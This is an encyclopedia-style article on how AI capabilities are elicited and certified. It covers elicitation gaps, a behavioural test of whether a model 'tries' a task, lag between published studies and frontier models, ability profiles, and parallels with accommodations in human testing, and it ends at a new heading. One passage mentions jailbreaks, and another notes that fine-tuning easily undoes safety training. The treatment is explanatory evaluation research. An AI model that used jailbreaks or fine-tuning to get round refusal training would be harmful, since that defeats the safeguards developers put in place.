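# Eliciting and certifying what an AI system can do

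## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something?

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a kind of task, such as multiplying numbers, finding a flaw in a program or planning a laboratory procedure. Developers use these tests to compare one model with the next, and Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues point out in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026) that regulation increasingly requires them too. A test yields a score, but people usually want to know whether the system can or cannot do the task, and a fair number of conditions must hold before the score supports either conclusion.

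The following case is invented, adapted from an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A researcher wants to know whether a large language model can multiply. (A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every fragment that might come next; software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats.) She gives the model 1,000 problems, each asking for the product of two eight-digit numbers, and tells it to give only the answer. It gets 31% right. She then connects the network, unchanged, to a calculator program, adds two sentences on how to call it, and runs the problems again. This time 99% of the answers are right. Do these results show that the model can multiply?

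Part of the trouble is that "it" can mean either the model or the system. The *model* is the trained network itself, made up of an architecture (the layout of its computations) and parameters (the numbers fixed by training). A *scaffold*, which some authors call a harness, is the program that carries the model's requests to the calculator and brings back the results. Bigger scaffolds also feed the model new inputs and manage its memory. A *system* is a model together with the scaffold, tools and settings that someone uses it with. So the researcher has tested one model and two systems.

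The *configuration* is everything about a test run other than the model and the tasks: the wording of the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, how much intermediate reasoning the model may write out, how the software samples from the model's scores, and the computing budget. The 1,000 problems and the rule for marking them form a *benchmark*. *Elicitation* is deliberate work to find the conditions under which a model shows its full ability at a task. Giving the model a calculator here may count as elicitation, or it may make this a different test, depending on which aids are fair for the ability in question.

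### Scores and the elicitation gap

A simple notation keeps these parts separate. It is this reference's own and not standard in the field. For a fixed benchmark, S(M, C) is the score of model M in configuration C. Write C₀ for the configuration that the evaluator tested. The *elicitation gap* is then:

best S(M, C) within a stated budget − S(M, C₀)

Suppose the researcher also tests the model with written working but no calculator, and the score rises to 58%. The gap for her plain test is 58 − 31 = 27 points on a budget that allows written working and no tools, and 99 − 31 = 68 points on one that allows a calculator. A gap reported without its budget is therefore nearly meaningless. Each figure is also a lower bound on the true gap, give or take sampling error, because she can only compare the configurations she thought of, and a better one may exist.

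*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives conditions under which an average over test items estimates performance on new ones. The items must be independent of the model, so its training must not have included them. There must also be enough items, drawn independently from one population. With 1,000 items and a score of 31%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 28% to 34%, which is a decent estimate of how the model does on eight-digit products when asked in that way. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any larger conclusion needs added assumptions, which the evaluator should state and support with evidence. The conclusion that the model cannot multiply assumes that a bare question gave it a fair chance, and the 58% counts heavily against that assumption.

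### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished *competence*, the ability someone has, from *performance*, what they manage on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imaginary man, Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin gets some of them wrong when the room is badly lit or he is distracted, but nobody would conclude that he has lost the ability.

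The distinction often matters for language models, because S(M, C) can change while M stays the same. Worked examples in the prompt and requests for step-by-step reasoning raise scores on many tasks, and better sampling methods also help. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers got a significant improvement by changing only how the software splits text into tokens. Prompts known as jailbreaks get a model to give answers it otherwise refuses to give. Scores can also overstate an ability, since a model may pass a test using a method that has little to do with that ability.

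Voudouris and colleagues describe capabilities as dispositions, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Likewise, a *capability* is what a model or system would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, regardless of what it did in one test. This definition depends on what "reliably" and "suitable" mean, and most of the philosophical work is in specifying those two words.

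### Three conditions on an account of capability

Harding and Sharadin, philosophers at Stanford and the University of Hong Kong, start by asking what is wrong with a crude test in which a model is credited with an ability if and only if it succeeds on one instance of the task under one set of conditions. Even this test requires deciding what counts as doing the task. That is easy for two-digit addition, where the instances, which they call queries, are pairs of numbers and success means printing the sum. Other abilities require judgement. For example, success with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two are similar.

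The crude test still fails because it ignores *reliability*. Kevin might guess right about one vase. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every fragment of its output at random. UNIFORM has some chance of printing any text, including the correct answer to any question that has one, yet hardly any claim about what it can do is true. So an account should treat more reliable success over a range of queries as stronger evidence of an ability.

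An account of what it means to say that an AI system can do something should also distinguish competence from performance, by explaining how an ability can stay the same while different methods of eliciting it give different scores.

*Non-coincidence* is the condition that most shapes their account. Suppose Kevin correctly sorts a hundred vases as forgeries or genuine, but does it by separating the battered ones from the well-kept ones, and in this collection the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. He is reliable, but he still cannot detect forgeries. (He might also have memorised the collection, a problem with a large literature in machine learning.) An account has to explain why such success is no evidence of the ability and offer some way to recognise these cases.

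According to Harding and Sharadin, many practitioners work with a view that meets only the demands about reliability and performance. On this view, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, which is roughly what "configuration" means above. The view handles the case of Kevin's dark room, because failing under one set of conditions doesn't rule out reliably succeeding under another.

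But requiring success under only one favourable set of conditions is too weak a test. A prompting strategy is a function from queries to input texts, and an evaluator could choose one that writes the correct sum at the end of every question. A model that can only copy would then score 100% at addition. Measuring the elicitation gap carries the same risk. Someone who searches for the configuration with the highest S(M, C) without checking what produced the score may end up with a prompt that leaks the answers.

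### What "trying" means for a network

Harding and Sharadin's remedy adapts an idea about human abilities. Early in the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something if she would do it were she to choose to. Later writers replaced choosing with trying. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". More precisely, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across queries: if being directed at X best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds at X.

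"Trying" is shorthand for a claim about what explains the output, and it does not require supposing that the network wants anything. We can check an explanation by testing what it predicts when circumstances change. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test, in which the output counts as directed at X if it changes when we alter the input in ways that matter for X and stays the same when we alter it in ways that do not.

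Their worked example is the question "What is 23 + 34?", to which a model replies 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but should still be 57 when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that behaves this way passes the test, and since 57 is correct, it also succeeds.

Now suppose the prompt starts with an instruction: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model prints 57 again. Because it is following the instruction, replacing 23 with 24 should make no difference, but changing the 57 in the instruction should change the output to match. Repeating the number on request explains the output better than addition does, so the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. In a third variant, the instruction asks for a random number between 50 and 60. A fair draw from these eleven whole numbers gives 57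 about one time in eleven. Here, even a change that should not matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, may well change the answer.

An output can be directed at addition and still be wrong. Suppose a model answers 56 to the original question, and 57 when 23 is changed to 24. It is responding to the right features of the input, but its answers are off by one. On this account, the model tries to add and fails, which is the kind of case that counts as evidence against its having the ability.

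Taken literally, however, a model could pass the two-part test for addition by subtracting, since it would still change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the phrasing does. To rule out subtraction, researchers need to change the input in a way that would affect a sum and a difference differently. Swapping the two numbers works because it leaves a sum unchanged but reverses the sign of a difference. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about rival explanations in general, and they do not claim that their test is the only one or always adequate. For some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. Behaviour alone will also never single out one explanation, so researchers may sometimes need to look at the network's internal computations.

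To apply the test, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not directed at the task, and calculates the success rate among the rest. She should decide in advance how to judge whether an output is directed at the task. The resulting rate can differ greatly from an ordinary score. If a model refuses 700 of 1,000 questions, attempts 300, and gets 285 of those right (again, invented numbers), its ordinary score is 28.5%, but its success rate when it "tries" is 95%.

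Harding and Sharadin distinguish how often a model attempts a task from how often its attempts succeed, and use this distinction to explain what various techniques do. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than a different one. Step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, mostly makes the model attempt harmful tasks less often, while the success rate of its attempts stays about the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition, along with the warning that a model can fail at a task it has the competence to do.

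### Where the model ends and the test conditions begin

All this assumes that we can say which parts of a system belong to the model. The core of a language model is a function that maps a list of text fragments, called tokens, to a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. To read and write text, it also needs a tokenizer to cut text into tokens and a sampling procedure to choose a token based on the scores. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and connections to other programs.

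Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function, and so with an architecture and a set of parameters. The tokenizer, the sampling procedure and everything else belong to the background conditions. They choose this convention because evaluators in practice vary these things while still talking about the same model. The convention rests on what they call the fixed-point perspective, the rule that it makes sense to count a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations.

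It seems appropriate to them to treat an elaborate scaffold, such as one that chains many calls to a language model together, as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. The thought behind this is sound, but it does not obviously follow from the rule. The rule is about what stays fixed, and a complicated scaffold can still vary from one test to the next. What counts as part of the model also depends on who applies the rule. An outside tester who can only reach a product through its website always meets the same content filter and would have to count it as part of the model, while the developer, who can switch it off, would not. It is simpler to keep "model" for the network and say that a new scaffold makes a new *system*.

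The label doesn't matter much as long as somebody states which thing the claim is about. Voudouris and colleagues say it could be the bare network, the network with its deployment settings and filters, the network in interaction with users, or the whole product. They argue that no choice among these is correct for every purpose, and compare the problem to a fragile glass inside a protective box. The glass is still fragile, and an evaluator has to know whether she is measuring the glass alone or the glass and box together. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point with an imaginary perfect content filter. The model and filter together cannot produce the harmful text, but the model keeps its general ability, which the filter masks.

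That also answers the question about multiplication. The system with the calculator can produce eight-digit products. Its outputs depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing, so they pass the behavioural test. The network contributes by recognising that the question calls for a product and passing the right numbers to the calculator. For unaided multiplication, the relevant figures are the 31% and the 58%, and whether 58% is reliable enough to count as "can" depends on what the word is used for.

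### One success in a thousand, and success after more training

Rare successes are harder to interpret on this account. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in one of 1,000 outputs. If all 1,000 outputs were directed at the problem, the model tried and failed 999 times, so on this account it lacks the capability in that configuration. If the other 999 outputs were refusals, the model succeeded on its only try, which is very little evidence that it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution wherever a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. The obvious next step is to look for a configuration in which it tries more often.

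The configuration can also be changed so that software draws many answers from the model and runs each through an automatic checker, which keeps the first correct one. If each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being correct, 1,000 answers will include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. About 4,600 answers raise the probability to 99%. Harding and Sharadin themselves count sampling procedures as background conditions, so there now seems to be a set of conditions in which success is reliable.

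Unfortunately, the same recipe works for UNIFORM, given an enormous number of draws, because the checker supplies the sensitivity to the problem that random text lacks. It is much better to attribute the capability to the *system* of model, sampler and checker, state how many draws it needs per solution, and make no claim about the model by itself. The account permits this description but doesn't require it. How much the difference matters depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin allow the threshold for reliability to vary with the capability, and for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. An attacker who can easily check whether a piece of malicious code works may be satisfied with one success in a thousand attempts.

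Cases like this suggest that a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong format. Voudouris and colleagues propose that evaluators instead estimate a function, p(v | π, θ), which gives the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For multiplication, π might be the number of digits, and the result would be a curve showing where success begins to fall off, which a single percentage hides. They compare reporting a single percentage to dipping eight assorted indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea, noting that five of them react, and reporting a temperature of 62.5%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly treats a capability as a hidden quantity that predicts success when compared with the demands of each task.

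The graded view is attractive, and it fits Harding and Sharadin's account well enough, since one could draw such a curve for attempts alone. Its weakness is a lack of theory. It is easy to count digits, but nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a cybersecurity task hard for a language model, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, and without one the horizontal axis of the curve has no scale.

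If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, the success belongs to the fine-tuned model and not the original. They are two different models because fine-tuning changes the parameters, and a model is identified partly by its parameters. In the notation above, the success is a value of S(M′, C), not S(M, C). Harding and Sharadin see no principled alternative, because tuning an existing model and training a new one from its parameters differ only in degree.

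They do accept the result as indirect evidence about the original model. If a little extra training, compared with the original training, produces the ability, the model probably already had it. They suggest that the amount of computing needed might even measure how hard a capability is to elicit. But there is no agreed value for "a little", and only experiments on fine-tuning can show where training starts to teach a new ability instead of eliciting an existing one.

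### A model that never tries

The account has the most trouble with a model that nobody can get to try. Philosophers first met this problem in the human case. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) retells an example that Lehrer published in 1968. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy. If he tried to take a piece from a bowl, he would take one, but his aversion leaves him unable to try. The conditional is true of Larry, but it seems wrong to say that he can take the candy.

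The counterpart in machine learning is a model trained so successfully against hate speech that no prompt can get it to attempt any. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but many people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin raise this case as an objection to their own account. Their notion of trying is so thin that they are not sure whether the claim "it would succeed if it tried" is definitely true or false here. As a fallback, they offer an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017: an agent can do X if some action is practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would do X. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure practical availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. The perfectly trained model is extremely unlikely to produce such text, so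 under the amendment it lacks the ability.

Kittle argues that the amendment fails for people. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available, roughly, when the agent could reasonably conclude in favour of doing it. But Larry may not know that he has a phobia, so he could deliberate, choose the candy, and still be unable to try. Kittle also argues more generally that the added condition faces a dilemma. If it is a poor account of being able to try, there will be more counterexamples like Larry's. If it is a good account, it should serve as the account of ability in general, and the conditional should be dropped as unnecessary. Harding and Sharadin refer readers to Kittle's paper for discussion of the problem but do not answer this argument.

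This problem is less serious for models than it may seem. Kittle's dilemma depends on equating trying with acting, so that asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question. In Harding and Sharadin's account, whether a model tries depends on what best explains its output, and availability is a probability, so neither notion presupposes an ability. The conditional also adds information. In the invented run above, the model attempted 300 of 1,000 questions and got 285 right, and neither the attempt rate nor the success rate among attempts can be calculated from the other.

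Two problems remain. A model might write "57" because it added two numbers or because it was told to write it, so the probability of the text alone is not enough to determine how likely the model was to attempt addition. The more serious problem is that the probability of an attempt depends on the prompt. An evaluator can report that attempts were extremely rare under the prompts she used, but she cannot test all the others.

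One could look inside the network instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model has a capability for addition if it contains any circuit (a part of the network) that can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. On this view, the perfectly trained model may well keep its ability. This is the safer conclusion for dangerous capabilities because, as Harding and Sharadin note, even fine-tuning with no hostile purpose easily undoes present-day training against harmful answers. To confirm an ability this way, however, someone has to find the circuit. An evaluator who has not found one and has seen no attempts has no evidence about the ability either way, because a success rate is undefined without attempts.

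## Why test the individual system instead of relying on beliefs about its kind?

Most people learn what AI can do from reports of other people's tests. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical case. Researchers give clinical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with a bare prompt, no tools and no reasoning mode. The model does badly, and the researchers write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who sees the abstract or the headline concludes that language models cannot diagnose, which is reasonable given what she has read.

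The researchers measured one value of S(M, C), but the doctor has drawn a conclusion about every M and every C. She overlooks the model's age, although developers release new models every few weeks or months and a study can easily take a year to reach print. She also overlooks the model's tier. Developers sell models of several sizes at once, and GPT-4o mini was the smaller version of GPT-4o. Finally, she overlooks the configuration, which here was about as sparse as possible.

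### How far published tests trail the best models

To find out how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that mention language models. They found 112,303 papers and kept the 18,574 in which researchers had tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The search covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, with another category for everything else.

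They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test minus the score of the best model the researchers tested.

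The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of the papers had no gap because the researchers had tested the best model available. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in published tests improved at roughly two thirds of that pace.

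The median gap of 10.45 points is imprecise because most of the test dates behind it are guesses. Few researchers state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication when none was given. Assuming no delay between testing and publication raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that do state a date, the median is only 3.52. Those papers may be unusual, since researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully, and recording dates is much more common in medicine than in coding. It is still fair to conclude that the typical paper trails the best model of its day, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

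The evidence on tier is weaker. In 4,014 papers, the researchers tested a model when a better sibling of about the same age was already available, and the median difference was 12.63 points. But the selection rule includes only such papers, so the difference has to be positive. Nearly two thirds of these cases pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart, the longest gap the rule allows. Correcting GPT-4's date by one day removes that pairing and lowers the median to 8.54.

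### Conclusions about "AI"

Testing an old model would do little harm if the study's abstract named the model. But by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a category (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, coded the papers for this estimate because two people could not code all 18,574. Gringras and Salahshoor checked it against abstracts they had each coded independently. The model found only about three quarters of the conclusions that the human coding counted as general, but it rarely flagged one wrongly. It flagged a little over 40% of all abstracts, and correcting for what it missed raises this to 52.5%. Using one person's labels or the other's as the standard gives 50.2% or 58.6%, so "about half" is a safe summary.

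The coding of models was less reliable. The two coders named the same main model in only 72% of the papers that both included. This was below the minimum they had set in advance, and their plan required them to halt, but they continued. Their later checks still suggest a lag, with a median of 10.45 when they used the strongest model listed in each paper and 14.01 when they used the weakest.

A general conclusion is not always a mistake, but the audit's yes-or-no label does not distinguish a claim about "AI" based on a broad panel of the best models from one based on a single old model. The audit does not support the suspicion that researchers who report failures mostly tested older models. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in those with positive ones, and the interval around that difference includes zero.

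Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the tests with a better model, so they cannot tell how many of the published conclusions would change. The newest model will also fail some of the tasks that an old model failed. The audit does establish that someone reading a claim about what AI can do usually cannot tell from the abstract which system the claim is about.

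### Nine small losses

A test can fall short on age, tier and several parts of the configuration at once. To illustrate how modest losses might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor suppose that a test is deficient in nine ways, each of which leaves 90% of the performance that would otherwise have been there. If the losses are independent, they multiply:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The test would then show 39% of what the best setup could do. At 95% each, the nine factors leave 63%.

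They also try the calculation with real scores from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Nine downgrades reduce this score to 9.9%, about 12% of the original. Only three of the nine factors come from measured comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those comparisons also changes the model. For example, the comparison used for the scaffold factor also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other six factors are estimates based on the nearest published comparisons.

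Independence is doubtful for a more basic reason. Much of what a scaffold does is run tools, so removing the scaffold after the tools are gone may lower the score only a little further. Likewise, a model that reasons at length may do some of the planning that a scaffold would otherwise supply. In both cases, multiplication counts part of a loss twice. It can also err in the other direction when a task needs both a web search and a long calculation, since removing either one may bring the score close to zero.

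Gringras and Salahshoor grant that the factors interact and can compensate for one another. They also offer a second account, in which each deficiency sets a ceiling and only the lowest ceiling matters, so nine ceilings at 90% leave 90%. The same nine numbers can therefore give anything from 39% to 90%, or less than 39% if the losses reinforce each other. The only way to find out which result is right is to run the system with several of the factors changed together.

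### A result with a date in its title

A test is easy to repeat when it consists of questions on a computer, but much harder when it needs people, a laboratory and weeks of work. In that case, everyone has to rely on an outdated result for some time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a test. The trial addressed a worry about biological weapons. Language models do well on written questions about virology, but it is unclear whether they help an untrained person do laboratory work. To measure what a language model adds, the researchers recruited people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The investigators were blind to the assignment, independent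 judges decided who had succeeded, and the team registered its analysis plan before anyone looked at the groups. Most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were very short.

Random assignment makes this design strong, because if one group does better by more than chance allows, the models made the difference. But the conclusion covers only mid-2025 models used by novices on these five tasks. If the best models kept improving at the audit's rate of 12.5 points a year, they had gained about eight points by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

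A positive finding from such a trial would probably stay relevant for longer than a negative one. If the trial showed that the models helped, the finding would remain a good reason for concern, because a stronger model would presumably help at least as much unless its developer had trained it to refuse or had put a filter in front of it. If the trial showed no help, that would be evidence about the models the participants used, and a regulator in 2025 could reasonably have relied on it. But it would not show that AI cannot help novices in a laboratory, and every later release would make it a weaker guide to the systems people can get. A negative finding might also reflect how inexperienced people question a model, which a short course could change.

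### The case for knowledge of the class

The presumption that a stronger model would help at least as much is itself a belief about a class of systems. It is a sensible belief, and there are good reasons to hold others like it.

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Gringras and Salahshoor compared Epoch's index with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Across the 53 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.934, so either measure accounts for about 87% of the variance in the other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that much of this is due to size. Scale predicts benchmark performance so strongly that the hidden abilities researchers extract from the scores with standard statistical methods are largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Someone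 who knows a model's size and general standing therefore knows quite a lot about how it will do on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

Strong correlations between benchmark scores concern how models rank, so they don't show whether even the top model can do a given task. They also depend on which models and tests are sampled. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, point out that three studies of this kind found one, two and three general factors behind benchmark scores, and they attribute the disagreement to changing populations of models and narrow sets of tests. The method behind these studies can only detect abilities on which the sampled models differ, so it misses any ability that every model of a generation lacks. A belief about a class of models is therefore least informative about tasks that no model has done so far, which are often the ones people most want to know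 about.

Cost is a more practical argument for relying on general beliefs. Ten models, three reasoning settings, four scaffolds and a choice of tools or no tools make 240 systems, and nobody will test them all on everything. For the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to code their papers with GPT-5.4 mini but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. General knowledge is a good guide to where to spend a limited budget. A model far weaker than one that failed badly in the same configuration can probably wait, while a model somewhat stronger than one that nearly succeeded should be tested first.

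A single estimate can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Kearns proposes a statistical model that estimates a system's abilities partly from its size, then uses those abilities to predict its scores, allowing for measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate a system's size to its performance.

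### Limits that theorems place on an architecture

The strongest knowledge about a kind of system would be a proof that no model with a certain architecture can do a task, however its developer trains it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved results of this kind about transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

In one task, a ball is under one of five cups, and the system must use a written list of swaps to say where the ball ends up. A person follows the swaps one at a time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such a transformer, with a realistic limit on its numerical precision, can compute only what a certain class of fixed-depth circuits can compute. Most computer scientists believe, though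 nobody has proved, that these circuits cannot solve the task for lists of every length. If that is right, no amount of training will enable a transformer that answers immediately to do so either, though it may still manage short lists.

The limit disappears when the model can write down intermediate steps, because it can then note the ball's position after each swap and read its notes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a slightly generalised transformer can carry out any procedure of this sort, which reads items one by one and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Adding only a logarithmic number of steps helps little. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that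 an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

So if the conjecture holds, whether transformers can do this depends on a setting that users of many products can change. Very few of the abstracts in the audit disclose that setting. The positive theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, so someone has to test a particular trained network to find out whether it has them.

### Predicting from a system's own record

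No one can test a system on every task it might meet, so any useful evaluation has to extrapolate. One way to do this without relying on other systems is to find out which kinds of difficulty the system can handle, then compare a new task with those results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It partly supplies the scale of difficulty for many kinds of task that Voudouris and colleagues found missing.

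The method uses 18 written rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then gave the questions to 15 language models.

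For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 numbers make up an *ability profile*. In a simplified example with four scales, the profile predicts that a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. An average benchmark score provides neither the prediction nor the reason. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's page announcing the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another that makes heavier demands.

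For actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using only the demands of the questions and that model's own successes and failures. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The average over the 15 models, weighted towards the more capable ones, was:

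| What the predictor had not seen | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Entire tasks | 0.81 |
| Entire benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it took 300 hours of computing per model instead of four seconds and fell further behind as the questions became less familiar. The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated on familiar tasks, with an average error of about one percentage point.

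These results are good but easy to overstate. Microsoft advertises "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The matching figures in the preprint, 0.88 and 0.87, are AUROCs for new questions from familiar tasks. For unseen tasks, the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct, and even that share would need a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

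The drop to 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks matters more, since real uses often differ from the test set. It was largest for the models that reason at length, partly because the collection contained too few questions hard enough to make them fail. A profile also goes out of date, like any other result. Zhou and colleagues published theirs in March 2025, and a developer who releases a new model, or connects an old one to a new scaffold, has to run the questions again before the method can predict anything about it.

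## Which aids can a test allow without changing what it measures?

An evaluator who improves the conditions of a test has to decide how much help to give. Explaining the answer format in the prompt seems harmless, and including the answer ruins the test, but most aids are harder to judge. Examiners who test people have faced this problem for decades, mainly with candidates who have disabilities, and they have terms for describing it.

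### Readers, pencils and time limits

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that three American professional associations publish jointly, distinguish two kinds of change to how somebody takes a test. As Lovett (2023) summarises the 2014 edition in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, an *accommodation* removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, so scores remain comparable with those from the standard test. A *modification* changes which ability the test measures, so the scores are no longer comparable.

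In one of Lovett's examples, a student with a serious visual impairment takes an American history exam, and the school provides a reader who speaks the questions aloud. The reader is an accommodation because the exam is meant to measure knowledge of history, not the ability to see print. In a reading exam, the same reader would perform the skill being tested. *Accommodating Test-Takers with Disabilities* (2019) quotes American employment regulators who reason in the same way. An employer may require an applicant with dyslexia to take a written test if the test is meant to measure reading, and may enforce a time limit if it is meant to measure speed.

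Lovett distinguishes *target skills*, which a test is meant to measure, from *access skills*, which a candidate needs just to take the test. In a psychometrics exam, calculating a standard error is a target skill. Access skills include seeing the page, staying attentive and filling in circles with a pencil. Aids should make up only for missing access skills.

This works if the examiner has defined the target, which often takes more than a single word. "Reading" covers both turning print into words and understanding the words. An aid that reads the text aloud does all of the first and little of the second, so it could be acceptable in a test of comprehension. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) note in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* that the definition of an accessible test contains this ambiguity, because it refers to a target that the test's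 developer chose and that others may dispute.

### The interaction test

Examiners also have an experimental check. If an aid only removes an obstacle, it should help the people who face the obstacle much more than the people who do not. Let A₀ and A₁ be the average scores without and with the aid for those who face it, and B₀ and B₁ the averages for everyone else. The *interaction* is then:

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

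Suppose a reader raises the average from 40 to 70 for students who cannot see the page, and from 72 to 73 for the others. The interaction is 30 − 1 = 29 points, which is what an accommodation should produce. If extra time raises the two averages from 40 to 55 and from 72 to 84, the interaction is only 3 points. (These numbers are invented.)

Experimental results are mixed. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes a review by Sireci and colleagues of studies from 1990 to 2002. Of the 14 experiments it lists on students with disabilities, six showed the interaction, two showed it partly and six did not. In four of the six that did not, the students with disabilities gained nothing from the aid. Sireci and colleagues called the hypothesis "on shaky ground" because students without disabilities typically gain too, especially from extra time.

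The interaction test provides useful evidence, but it cannot replace a decision about which skills the test is meant to measure. An aid that helps everybody is not necessarily a modification, because the time limit, for example, may be an irrelevant obstacle for everybody. In that case, Lovett advises asking again whether the aid interferes with the target skills and, if it does not, considering giving it to all candidates. A large interaction does not prove that an aid is an accommodation either. A calculator in an arithmetic exam helps the weakest students most, because the best have little room to improve, but it does the arithmetic that the exam is meant to test. In one study of simplified English, the gap between native speakers and learners narrowed mainly because the native speakers did worse.

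### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

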